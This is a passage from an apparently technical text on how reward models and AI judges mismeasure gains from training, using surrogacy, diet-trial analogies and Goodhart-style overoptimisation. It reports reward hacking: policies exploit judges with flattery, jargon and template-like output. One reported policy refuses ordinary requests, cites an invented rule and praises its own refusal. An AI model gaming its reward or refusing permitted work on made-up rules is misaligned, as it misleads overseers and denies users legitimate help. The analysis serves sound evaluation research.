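In the worked example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which is good by current standards. Training raises the true pass rate by 2 percentage points, to 65%, but the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for answers in the trained model's style. The measured difference is 0.85 × 2 − 3 × 0.65 = −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline.

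An evaluator might not know how much the judge's error rates differ between the two models but be confident that neither rate differs by more than η. The true difference then lies between (measured difference − η)/J and (measured difference + η)/J. If η is 3 points, the measured difference of −0.25 points in this example is compatible with anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2. Many reported improvements are only a few points, so even a bound that seems tight can leave it unclear whether the model improved or got worse.

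In the study of follow-up prompts from the previous section, Crayton measured this distortion directly by comparing automatic labels for responses to the same 300 question–model pairs under several prompts. The questions concerned invented films, cities and scientists. According to the automatic scorer, a prompt expressing certainty that the model knew the answer raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. The increase was only 2.3 points according to the reference rater, a separate language model, and a second language model gave the same figure. The scorer thus overstated the increase by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). For a different pair of prompts, the scorer and the reference rater agreed to within half a point. No human labelled these responses, so the reference raters could share a mistake, but the results show why a scorer that is accurate for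 one comparison may not be accurate for another.

### Equal quality or equal scores

Two conditions that sound alike can each justify a correction:

- non-differential error: R is independent of A given V
- surrogacy: V is independent of A given R.

Surrogacy means that outputs with the same score have the same distribution of quality in both arms. The term comes from medicine, where a quick measurement such as tumour shrinkage may serve as a surrogate for survival. Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that once a good surrogate is known, knowing the treatment should give no further information about the true outcome.

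The two conditions lead to different answers from the same data. Take the shared error rates again, 0.9 and 0.7, and let the judged pass rate rise from 0.60 to 0.66. An evaluator who has gold labels only for the reference arm knows that 50% of its answers are correct, including 75% of those the judge passed and 12.5% of those it failed. Assuming non-differential error, the evaluator applies the Rogan–Gladen formula and gets a true pass rate of 0.60 in the trained arm, a gain of 0.10. Assuming surrogacy, the evaluator expects 75% of the trained model's passes and 12.5% of its fails to be correct as well:

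0.66 × 0.75 + 0.34 × 0.125 = 0.54,

a gain of only 0.04. The verdicts and the reference labels fit both stories equally well.

If error is non-differential, surrogacy fails because an answer the judge passes is more likely to be correct when more of the answers are correct. The share of the judge's passes that are right rises from 75% to 82% (0.54/0.66), although the judge hasn't changed. The same happens with continuous scores. When quality and classical error are both normally distributed, with reliability ρ, the trained model's outputs are on average (1 − ρ)Δ better than reference outputs with the same score. Predicting quality from the score therefore recovers only ρΔ, the attenuation described in the previous section.

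This conflict is general. Suppose that both conditions hold and that every combination of quality and score is possible, meaning that the joint density is positive everywhere. Pool the outputs of the two arms, and consider the probability that an output came from the trained model, given its quality v and its score r. Under non-differential error, the score carries no information about the arm once quality is known, so this probability depends on v alone:

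P(A = 1 | V = v, R = r) = g(v).

Under surrogacy, quality carries no information about the arm once the score is known, so the same probability depends on r alone:

P(A = 1 | V = v, R = r) = h(r).

Hence g(v) = h(r) for every v and every r. If r is fixed while v varies, h(r) does not change, so g must be constant, and the constant must equal the trained arm's share of the pooled outputs. Knowing an output's quality and score then does not help predict which model wrote it. Both quantities have the same distribution in the two arms, so the training change affected neither.

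Statisticians call this result the intersection property of conditional independence. It does not require a positive density. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) shows that, for continuous densities, the property holds if a chain of possible combinations of quality and score links every quality to every other, with each step changing only the quality or only the score. A pass/fail judge that passes some wrong answers but never fails a right one provides such a chain.

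The exceptions are narrow. One is a perfect instrument. If the score and quality determine each other, both conditions hold whatever training does, as *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) describes for variables that are functions of one another. Another exception follows from a counterexample by Peters. If every output is either clearly bad or clearly good, and the reward model never confuses the two groups but scores noisily within each, then a training change that only moves outputs from the bad group to the good one satisfies both conditions. A very accurate reward model comes close to the perfect case because (1 − ρ)Δ is small, but its scores also need the least correction.

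The evaluator therefore usually has to choose between assuming non-differential error and assuming surrogacy. Dividing by a slope and applying the Rogan–Gladen formula both require non-differential error. Any method that estimates the expected quality at each score from labelled reference outputs, then applies those estimates to the trained arm, requires surrogacy. After a change that had some effect, at most one of these conditions can hold exactly, unless the possible combinations of quality and score fall into unconnected groups, as in the two exceptions above. Neither condition is guaranteed to hold. Surrogacy in this sense concerns single outputs. A different kind of surrogacy concerns whether gains in score predict real gains across many product changes, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* constructs cases in which each kind holds without the other.

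### What dieters report

Optimising against a reward model can make its error differential, but the problem predates reward models and can arise without an optimiser or any intent to deceive. It can occur in trials of diet programmes, which often rely on participants' own reports of what they ate, because the programme can change how they report as well as what they eat.

Randomisation does not prevent this error, because it makes the arms alike before treatment and here the treatment itself causes the error. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, gives the example of an experiment that presents a claim as coming from either a scientific or a religious authority. People shown the scientist may overstate their confidence to look good to the researchers, which creates the appearance of an effect where there is none. Giving both models the same prompts likewise does not prevent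 error caused by the training.

*Assessing Dietary Outcomes in Intervention Studies* (Kirkpatrick, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes two large trials in which the error went in different directions. In the Women's Health Initiative, women in the programme under-reported their energy intake by about 5% more than women in the comparison arm. In the Women's Healthy Eating and Living Study, reports in the programme arm became more accurate. Some participants may want to appear compliant, but others pay more attention to what they eat. Changing what people eat can also change the error. If people tend to misreport soda but not milk, someone who switches from soda to milk will report more accurately without becoming more careful or honest.

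The low-sodium diet trial from the previous section provides numbers for the bias formula. Keogh and colleagues compared participants' reports with sodium in their urine, which they treated as an unbiased but noisy measure after adjusting for sodium that the body doesn't excrete that way. On the transformed scale used in the analysis, the fitted lines were

usual diet: report = 0.287 + 0.799 × intake
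low-sodium diet: report = 1.534 + 0.494 × intake.

Mean true intake was 4.612 on the usual diet and 4.123 on the low-sodium diet, a true effect of −0.49. The gap between the lines at 4.612 is 1.247 − 0.305 × 4.612 = −0.16, so dieters reported less sodium than other people who ate the same amount, which exaggerates the effect. Their reports also reflected only about half of any true difference, which shrinks the effect to 0.494 × (−0.489) = −0.24. Together the two errors give a measured effect of −0.40, which is closer to the truth than either error alone would give. The intercepts are imprecise, so this split between the two errors is rough. Correcting as though both arms shared a line would overshoot, because dividing by a slope of 0.65, midway between the two, turns −0.40 into −0.62.

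Allowing separate lines removes that bias but can also remove the benefit of the cheaper measurement. When Keogh and colleagues kept the urine data for only 10% of participants, the standard error of the estimated effect was 0.138 from the urine data alone, and adding everyone's reports did not reduce it. Assuming a common line reduced it to 0.109. In simulations modelled on this trial, where that assumption was false, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true effect as little as 85% of the time.

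Errors that offset each other are a poor basis for trusting a result. Aaby and Siddique (2021), in *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet*, built simulations from another sodium trial, the Trials of Hypertension Prevention, in which the true effect was a 22% reduction. With the error parameters estimated from that trial, their formula gives a reported reduction of about 23%, but it comes this close only because under-reporting in the treated arm happened to offset the effect of reports that were only weakly related to true intake. Changing the difference in slopes between the arms from about −0.03 to −0.05 raises the reported reduction to 32%. Across their differential scenarios, with 372 people per arm, the 95% intervals contained the true effect between 0.6% and 89.8% of the time. They note that recruiting more people can restore lost power but does not reduce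 the bias.

Data from the same trial also show how easy it is to confuse the two independence conditions. Pittman, Stuart and Siddique (2020), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in Dietary Sodium in Longitudinal Intervention Studies*, found that after six months, people in the sodium-reduction arm had urinary sodium 0.81 standard deviations lower than controls who reported the same intake. In a second trial, PREMIER, the difference was 0.10 and not significant. They interpret the large difference as evidence that measurement error varies by arm. It is strong evidence against surrogacy, and it means that a calibration learned from the controls would understate the programme's effect. But it does not show that the dieters reported differently at the same true intake. Reports were so weakly related to urinary sodium that, even if people in both arms reported in the same way, most of a real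 reduction would remain after matching them on reported intake.

Not every programme changes how people report their diet. *Differential reporting of fruit and vegetable intake among youth* found no evidence that a behavioural nutrition programme made the treated group's reports less accurate, although person-specific bias was larger among the controls. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect less differential error from food taxes or product placement than from counselling, which directly targets how people think about what they eat.

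## How optimising against a reward model makes its error differential

In the diet trials, the programme changed how people reported what they ate. A reward model's error can become differential even if the model scores each text the same before and after training, because training changes which texts the policy writes.

Suppose a reference model generates four kinds of response to a prompt, all equally often. Their true quality is 5 or 7, and the reward model's error is −1 or +1 whatever the quality, so the scores are 4, 6, 6 and 8. A developer samples two responses and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The average score rises from 6 to 6.75, but average quality rises only from 6 to 6.375, so half of the measured gain is error.

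The error is unrelated to quality in the reference model's output but related to it in the selected output. Selection raises the share of quality-5 responses with an error of +1 from 50% to 80%, because a weak response is rarely selected without a favourable error. Among quality-7 responses, the share rises from 50% to 64%. The error is now differential because responses of equal quality receive different scores, on average, depending on the arm.

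### How fast the error grows

The ideal policy under a KL penalty does the same thing more smoothly. With s = 1/β for the strength of optimisation, the formula given earlier becomes

π_s(y) = π₀(y) × exp(sR(y)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the average of exp(sR) over the reference model's responses. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof that, on the penalised objective, any other policy falls short of this one by exactly 1/s times its KL divergence from π_s. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists were using it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers later rediscovered it largely on their own.

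Let f be any property of a response, such as its length, its quality or the reward model's error on it. Its average under the new policy is

E_s[f] = E₀[f exp(sR)] / E₀[exp(sR)].

Differentiating with respect to s by the quotient rule gives

d/ds E_s[f] = E_s[fR] − E_s[f] E_s[R] = **Cov_s(f, R)**.

Optimisation therefore raises the average of any quantity that correlates positively with the score, at a rate equal to their covariance under the current policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the total change in this average from the reference policy as Cov₀(f, exp(sR)) / Z(s).

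Since R = V + e, the rates for quality and error are

- quality: Cov_s(V, R) = Var_s(V) + Cov_s(V, e)
- error: Cov_s(e, R) = Var_s(e) + Cov_s(V, e).

Even if the error e is uncorrelated with quality V (Cov(V, e) = 0), its covariance with the score is Var(e), because the score includes the error. The average error therefore starts to rise as soon as optimisation begins.

The normal distribution gives exact numbers. Let V and e be independent among the reference model's responses, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The weight exp(sR) splits into exp(sV) × exp(se), and multiplying a normal density of variance 1 by exp(sv) moves its mean up by s without changing its shape. At s = 1, average quality rises by 1.0, average error by 1.0 and the average score by 2.0. The KL divergence grows at the rate s × Var_s(R), an identity proved in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026). The variance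 of the score stays at 2, so the divergence is s², or 1 nat at s = 1. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

Best-of-n gives the same even split between quality and error. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, and the score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages about 2.5. Because quality and error enter the score symmetrically, each accounts for half of that average.

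| Method | Score gain | Quality gain | Error gain | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, s = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reweighting, s = 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 5.9 |

In the reweighted arm with s = 1, quality and error are still independent, and each still has variance 1. Its scoring line has the same slope as the reference arm's but sits 1 point higher. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 in both arms, so a developer who used gold labels to check this correlation separately in each arm would find nothing wrong, even though half of the reported gain is false.

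If quality has variance σ² and error variance τ², quality rises by sσ² and error by sτ². The real share of the gain is σ²/(σ² + τ²), which is the reliability ρ. This is regressional Goodhart, the mildest version of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues write it as a prediction of average quality from the score:

E[V | R = r] = E[V] + ρ × (r − E[R]).

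Classical error leaves the difference in means unbiased when the score isn't used to choose the outputs, but when it is, the same noise inflates the estimated effect by a factor of 1/ρ. Pure selection still preserves surrogacy, because the weight on a response depends only on its score.

### When the inflation vanishes

Weak optimisation against a reward model leaves its average error unchanged if the error is uncorrelated with the score across the reference model's outputs. This holds for optimisation of any strength if the average error is the same at every score.

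A constant error meets this condition. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks every response correctly.

A second case is a score that equals the best prediction of quality from the available evidence. Aouad and colleagues prove that when the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparison data, any policy that uses only those data and the prompt has an expected proxy reward equal to its expected true reward. In the normal example, halving every score produces a score of this kind. The same responses are selected, and the halved score and quality both rise by 1.0. The error now depends on quality, because the halved score underrates good responses and overrates poor ones by just enough to offset the effect of selection. But if a real gain came from elsewhere, such as a repaired tool, the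 halved score would rise by only half of it, so no single scaling is right for both kinds of change.

Calibrated probabilities of correctness are also predictions of this kind, which is consistent with the flat gap between reward and accuracy in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. The protection lasts only while the predictions stay correct, on average, for the responses that optimisation favours.

### Accuracy within a prompt

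Reweighting and best-of-n both compare responses to the same prompt, so only the variances and covariances within a prompt matter. But developers often validate a judge with a single correlation pooled across prompts. That correlation partly reflects how well the judge's scores track differences in average response quality between prompts, which does not help it choose between two responses to the same prompt.

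Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and treated reference labels released with the data as the truth. The correlation between score and label was 0.47 over the whole pool but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Choosing the top-scoring response gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. It found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

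Landesberg's figures also imply how much such selection would inflate a gain. Both measures are on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming linear relationships, a 0.10 increase in score corresponds to an increase in quality of about 0.04 within a prompt, but about 0.08 over the pooled data. A developer who used the pooled relationship to convert a gain from selection into quality would therefore claim about twice the real improvement.

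Part of the weakness came from coarse scoring. The judge used only about 20 distinct values, so two thirds of the pairs within a prompt were ties. Asking the judge to compare two responses directly raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61% on a separate set of 7,000 pairs. Landesberg studied one round of selection with a fixed judge and excluded repeated training, but the ideal policy depends on the same within-prompt differences.

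### Heavy tails and errors tied to quality

With independent normal errors, stronger optimisation always brings some real improvement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this improvement can disappear if errors have heavy tails. The distribution of a variable R is heavy-tailed when P(R > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t increases, so that exp(at) × P(R > t) grows without limit for every a > 0.

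Their construction takes the responses that score above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Each scores more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average score. The cost in divergence is about

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(R > t)].

With a heavy tail, this KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. Suppose P(R > t) = 1/t³ for large t, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives 1% of its probability to extreme responses, and its average score rises by at least 10 with a divergence of less than 0.2 nats. With t = 100,000, it gives them 0.01%, and the same rise requires about 0.003 nats. In the normal example, a divergence of 0.2 nats would allow a rise of only 0.9. If quality is light-tailed, the average quality of a policy this close to the reference can hardly have changed, so nearly all the gain in score is error. A KL penalty cannot rule such policies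 out, because it is almost zero for them.

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, average quality returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

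They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normal, and so did one reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. It was unclear whether the other model's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would raise the average score much without a large KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. This is evidence for light tails in two fairly small reward models, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

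Even when the reward model's error has light tails, selecting for higher scores may not keep raising quality if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a reward model that scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but middling ones with a lot of noise. Its error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive. Average quality therefore stops improving as the score threshold rises.

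Quality can also fall. By the covariance formula, this happens when Var_s(V) + Cov_s(V, e) is negative, meaning that the reward model overrates the policy's worse responses so much that higher scores tend to go with lower quality. For example, suppose that a reference model's ordinary responses have normally distributed quality with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the reward model scores them perfectly. Suppose also that one response in 1,000 is an exploit, with a quality of −2 and a score of 6.

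| Strength s | Share of exploits | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 6.4% | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.98 | 0.41 |
| 1.25 | 45% | 3.40 | −0.22 |
| 1.5 | 72% | 4.76 | −1.04 |

On the reference model's responses, this reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.97 with true quality, so it would pass almost any validation test. Training against it improves the policy at first. Further training mainly exploits the reward model's error, and the score rises faster than before while true quality collapses.

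Experiments confirm that a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts the results of optimising against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n selection worked, but only 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Measuring accuracy on more responses per prompt made it a better predictor, even with the same annotation budget.

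### The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues were the first to chart this rise and fall systematically. In their simulation, they labelled the response with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one in each pair. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They optimised it by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, mostly with no KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

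The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score's rise and fall fitted these curves, with d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is not the penalty coefficient in the training objective. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully as a prediction up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

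Both scores start at zero for the initial policy, so the gap between the two curves is the differential bias, to the extent that the rescaled proxy shares the gold model's units. In the normal example, d equals s, and quality and score both rise linearly, as d and 2d. Gao and colleagues accordingly interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart. Independent normal noise cannot make the gold curve decline, so they attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of the reward model on outputs unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues, working from theory, similarly suspect that the gold curve's decline reflects dependence between error and quality.

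Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more comparison data also reduced the damage. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence and its gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, which widened the gap. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

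### What later experiments changed

Several groups have since found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula above fitted the win rates well, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The problem persists without an explicit reward model because these methods still optimise towards preferences inferred from limited data.

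Aouad and colleagues studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. In their theoretical model, the true gain can't exceed roughly σ√(2 min{K, log M}), where K is the allowed divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons contain no more information for further optimisation to use. In their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, the growth of the peak fitted √(log M), although log M fitted nearly as well for the smaller proxies. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4, so collecting more data of the same kind postpones the peak only slowly.

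Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded the policy on a separate benchmark with both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's scores by a constant, so it could not make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. They acknowledge that Sonnet's errors might change with the policy, so they also examined the outputs, which had become more uniform and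 template-like.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of different sizes, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. Policies trained on judges that gave a score without reasoning first all ended up exploiting them. With larger judges this happened later, and scores from the gold judge peaked higher, but a KL penalty did not prevent it. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not reliably predict how well training on it would work. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (0.88 against 0.86 on a standard index). Yet the gold judge's scores fell for policies trained on the larger judge and kept rising for those trained on the smaller one. On inspection, one of these gains was also false, because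 the policy had learned a way of writing that the gold judge overrated too.

An initial improvement is not guaranteed either, because the covariance formula gives the starting direction as Cov₀(V, R), which can be negative. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose reward rose while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. The logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. If that were the divergence over whole responses, accuracy could have moved by at most 6 points, so the figure is probably an average per token, or else much of the early drop was chance. The final decline is not in doubt, because on 320 held-out questions the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

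*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as selection strengthens in best-of-n and some related methods. A developer with gold labels could therefore search for the peak. The reward model's score alone cannot locate it, because that score rises both before and after the peak.

### Training does more than reweight

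Reweighting is a useful model of training, but it leaves out two things that real reinforcement learning does.

The first is generalisation. Under reweighting, a response's probability changes only because of its own score relative to other responses to the same prompt. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy in which each response y has a vector of features φ(y) and its log-odds are a weighted sum of them. One step of training changes the log-odds of y in proportion to

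Σ_z π(z) × (R(z) − average score) × ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all responses z, including y itself. When z scores above average, every response with similar features becomes more likely, whatever its own score. Their analysis has a single prompt, but a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so habits can spread between them too. Yang and colleagues point to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across many rubrics. A policy that learns to open with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy this criterion everywhere at once, regardless of content.

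The second is reach, meaning which responses the optimiser can find. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that in the limit of strong optimisation, the ideal policy picks the highest-scoring response that the reference model could produce. That excludes very little because, as Wahi points out, a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. In practice, best-of-n is limited by the number of samples. If an exploit has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, best-of-1,000 will sample it on about one prompt in a million. Reinforcement learning can reach such an exploit gradually, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. A slightly more flattering answer scores well and becomes common, then an even more flattering one does, until the policy routinely writes texts that nobody would have found by sampling the reference model.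 Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence from the reference model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

The policy that deceived the gold judge in the experiment by Liu and colleagues had moved far from the reference model. In all of the more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected, it refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule against it, and added a note praising its own refusal. The strategy emerged late, with the gold judge's scores rising slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Gold labels on the reference model's responses would have given no warning, because that model would almost never have produced such a response.

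Generalisation also makes a response's new probability depend on more than its score. Training can change the probabilities of two equally scored responses differently if one resembles other high-scoring texts. Even surrogacy, which pure selection preserves, may therefore fail after real training.

Optimising against a reward model can make its error differential without changing the model's weights. Wahi reports a production system in which an automatic search revised the model's prompt. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

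### Errors that help training

Shang and colleagues divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial by how they affect the growth of true reward. For example, an error that lowers the score of a response already below the policy's average usually changes little, because training would not have favoured that response anyway.

Beneficial errors arise because training strengthens a response in proportion to both its current probability and its advantage in score. A mediocre response that the policy produces often can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent one that it produces rarely, and Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall at the mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score prevents this stall. The proofs assume a single prompt, a simple policy and exact gradients. In experiments with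 real language models, measures of reward-model accuracy that accounted for which errors do harm usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

They also show that errors on initially improbable responses are benign, but this guarantee weakens as training continues. It holds only if the initial probability of the misjudged responses is below a bound that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Rare exploits can therefore still be dangerous in a long enough run.

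A reward model error that helps training can still bias the evaluation. Suppose the reference model writes a poor response (quality 0) 60% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 39% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The reward model scores the poor and excellent responses correctly but gives the mediocre one a 0. Because of this error, training doesn't settle on the mediocre response, and the policy ends up always writing the excellent one. Average quality rises from 0.205 to 1, a gain of 0.795, while the average score rises from 0.01 to 1, a gain of 0.99. The reward model underrated the reference model by 0.195 on average but scored the trained policy correctly, so the measured gain overstates the true gain by about a quarter.

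## Corrections that rely on the training reward model's scores

A developer who suspects that part of a gain comes from exploiting the reward model's errors may have reward scores for both models but gold labels only for the reference model's outputs, perhaps left over from validating the reward model. Labelling the trained model's outputs would take more time and money, so the developer may want to estimate the reward model's error from the reference outputs and use that estimate to correct the trained model's scores.

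We can test these corrections on the normal example from the previous section, where quality and error are independent among the reference model's responses, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Optimising at strength s = 1 raises the average score by 2.0 but average quality by only 1.0. Using gold labels on the reference outputs, we would estimate a scoring line with slope b = 1 and a reliability of 0.5. In the table, D is the difference in mean scores, and m(r) is the average quality of reference outputs that score r.

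| Correction | Estimated effect | Assumption | Result (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | D | Average error is the same in both arms | 2.0 |
| Subtract the reference arm's average error from every score | D | Average error is the same in both arms | 2.0 |
| Divide by the reference arm's slope | D / b | Error is non-differential | 2.0 |
| Average several scores of each output | Difference in mean averaged scores | Error is noise that changes with each scoring | 2.0 |
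| Simulation-extrapolation | D, extrapolated to zero noise | Error is random noise of known variance | 2.0 |
| Use the arm as an instrument | cov(A, R) / var(A) | The arm is unrelated to the error | 2.0 |
| Regression calibration | Difference in mean m(R) | Surrogacy | 1.0 |

### Corrections that leave the gain unchanged

Subtracting the reference model's average error from every score shifts both arms equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Diet researchers face the same limit. Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019) point out in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* that studies validating diet reports usually measure people under ordinary conditions, so they don't estimate the error under treatment. In the PREMIER trial, the treated group's reported sodium after six months was 0.21 lower than the control group's on a logarithmic scale, but the sodium in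 their urine was only 0.10 lower. Subtracting the control group's average reporting error from both groups would have left the reported effect at 0.21, even if that error had been estimated perfectly.

Averaging repeated scores reduces only the part of the error that changes from one scoring to the next. In the best-of-16 example, the winning response scored 2.50 above average, half from quality and half from error. If half of the error variance is run-to-run noise in the judge, that noise accounts for 0.625 of the gain. A single fresh score of the winner removes this part on average and leaves a gain of 1.875. Averaging more fresh scores makes the estimate more precise, but it converges to 1.875 rather than the true gain of 1.25.

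Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates the effect of measurement error on a result by adding more error and tracking how the result changes. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes the usual steps. The analyst adds random noise with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the variance of the existing error, repeats the analysis about 100 times at each level, and averages the results. The analyst then fits a curve to these averages and extends it to estimate the result with no measurement error.

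Extrapolating back to zero noise works when noise flattens a regression line. In the normal example, predicting quality from the reference model's scores gives a slope of 0.5. Doubling the noise variance lowers the slope to 0.33, and tripling it lowers the slope to 0.25. The right curve through these points reaches the true slope of 1 at zero noise.

*A double SIMEX approach for bivariate random-effects meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that SIMEX also applies to errors in an outcome if the analyst knows their variance. But the added noise averages zero, so the difference in mean scores stays at 2.0 however much the analyst adds, and the extrapolated estimate is also 2.0. SIMEX increases the error in a standardised effect. The scores give 2.0/√2 = 1.41, and removing the estimated noise from the standard deviation raises this to 2.0, twice the true value.

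An instrument, in statistics, is a variable related to the quantity of interest but unrelated to the error in measuring it. The arm looks like a good candidate because the developer controls it and it strongly affects the scores. However,

cov(A, e) = P(A = 1) × P(A = 0) × differential bias,

so the arm is unrelated to the error only if the differential bias is zero, in which case the raw comparison needs no correction. The formula cov(A, R)/var(A) is just another way to write the difference in mean scores. Checkpoints from different stages of training are no better as instruments, because quality and error can both change as training proceeds.

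Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different instrument for remedying reward hacking: randomly assigned templates that constrain a response's format independently of its content. The method requires that the template affect human preference only through the response's true quality, not through surface features. Templates change surface features by design, so it is hard to see how they could meet this condition. Fokoué's formula also uses the true preference, which is missing for the trained arm. If reward scores replace it, any mistaken reward for bullet points or length enters the estimate directly. Making both models use the same template could still reduce the differential error from formatting, but it would not help when the reward model scores a false claim as if it were true.

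### Shared error rates on a pass/fail test

Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with the reference model's error rates turned a false gain of 0.10 into 0.17 in an earlier example, where training had made incorrect answers more convincing. Dividing the earlier formula for a judged difference by J shows what happened:

corrected difference = true difference + [(change in sensitivity) × θ₁ − (change in specificity) × (1 − θ₁)] / J.

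In the example, specificity fell by 0.2, half of the trained model's answers were incorrect, and J was 0.6, so the error is 0.2 × 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.17.

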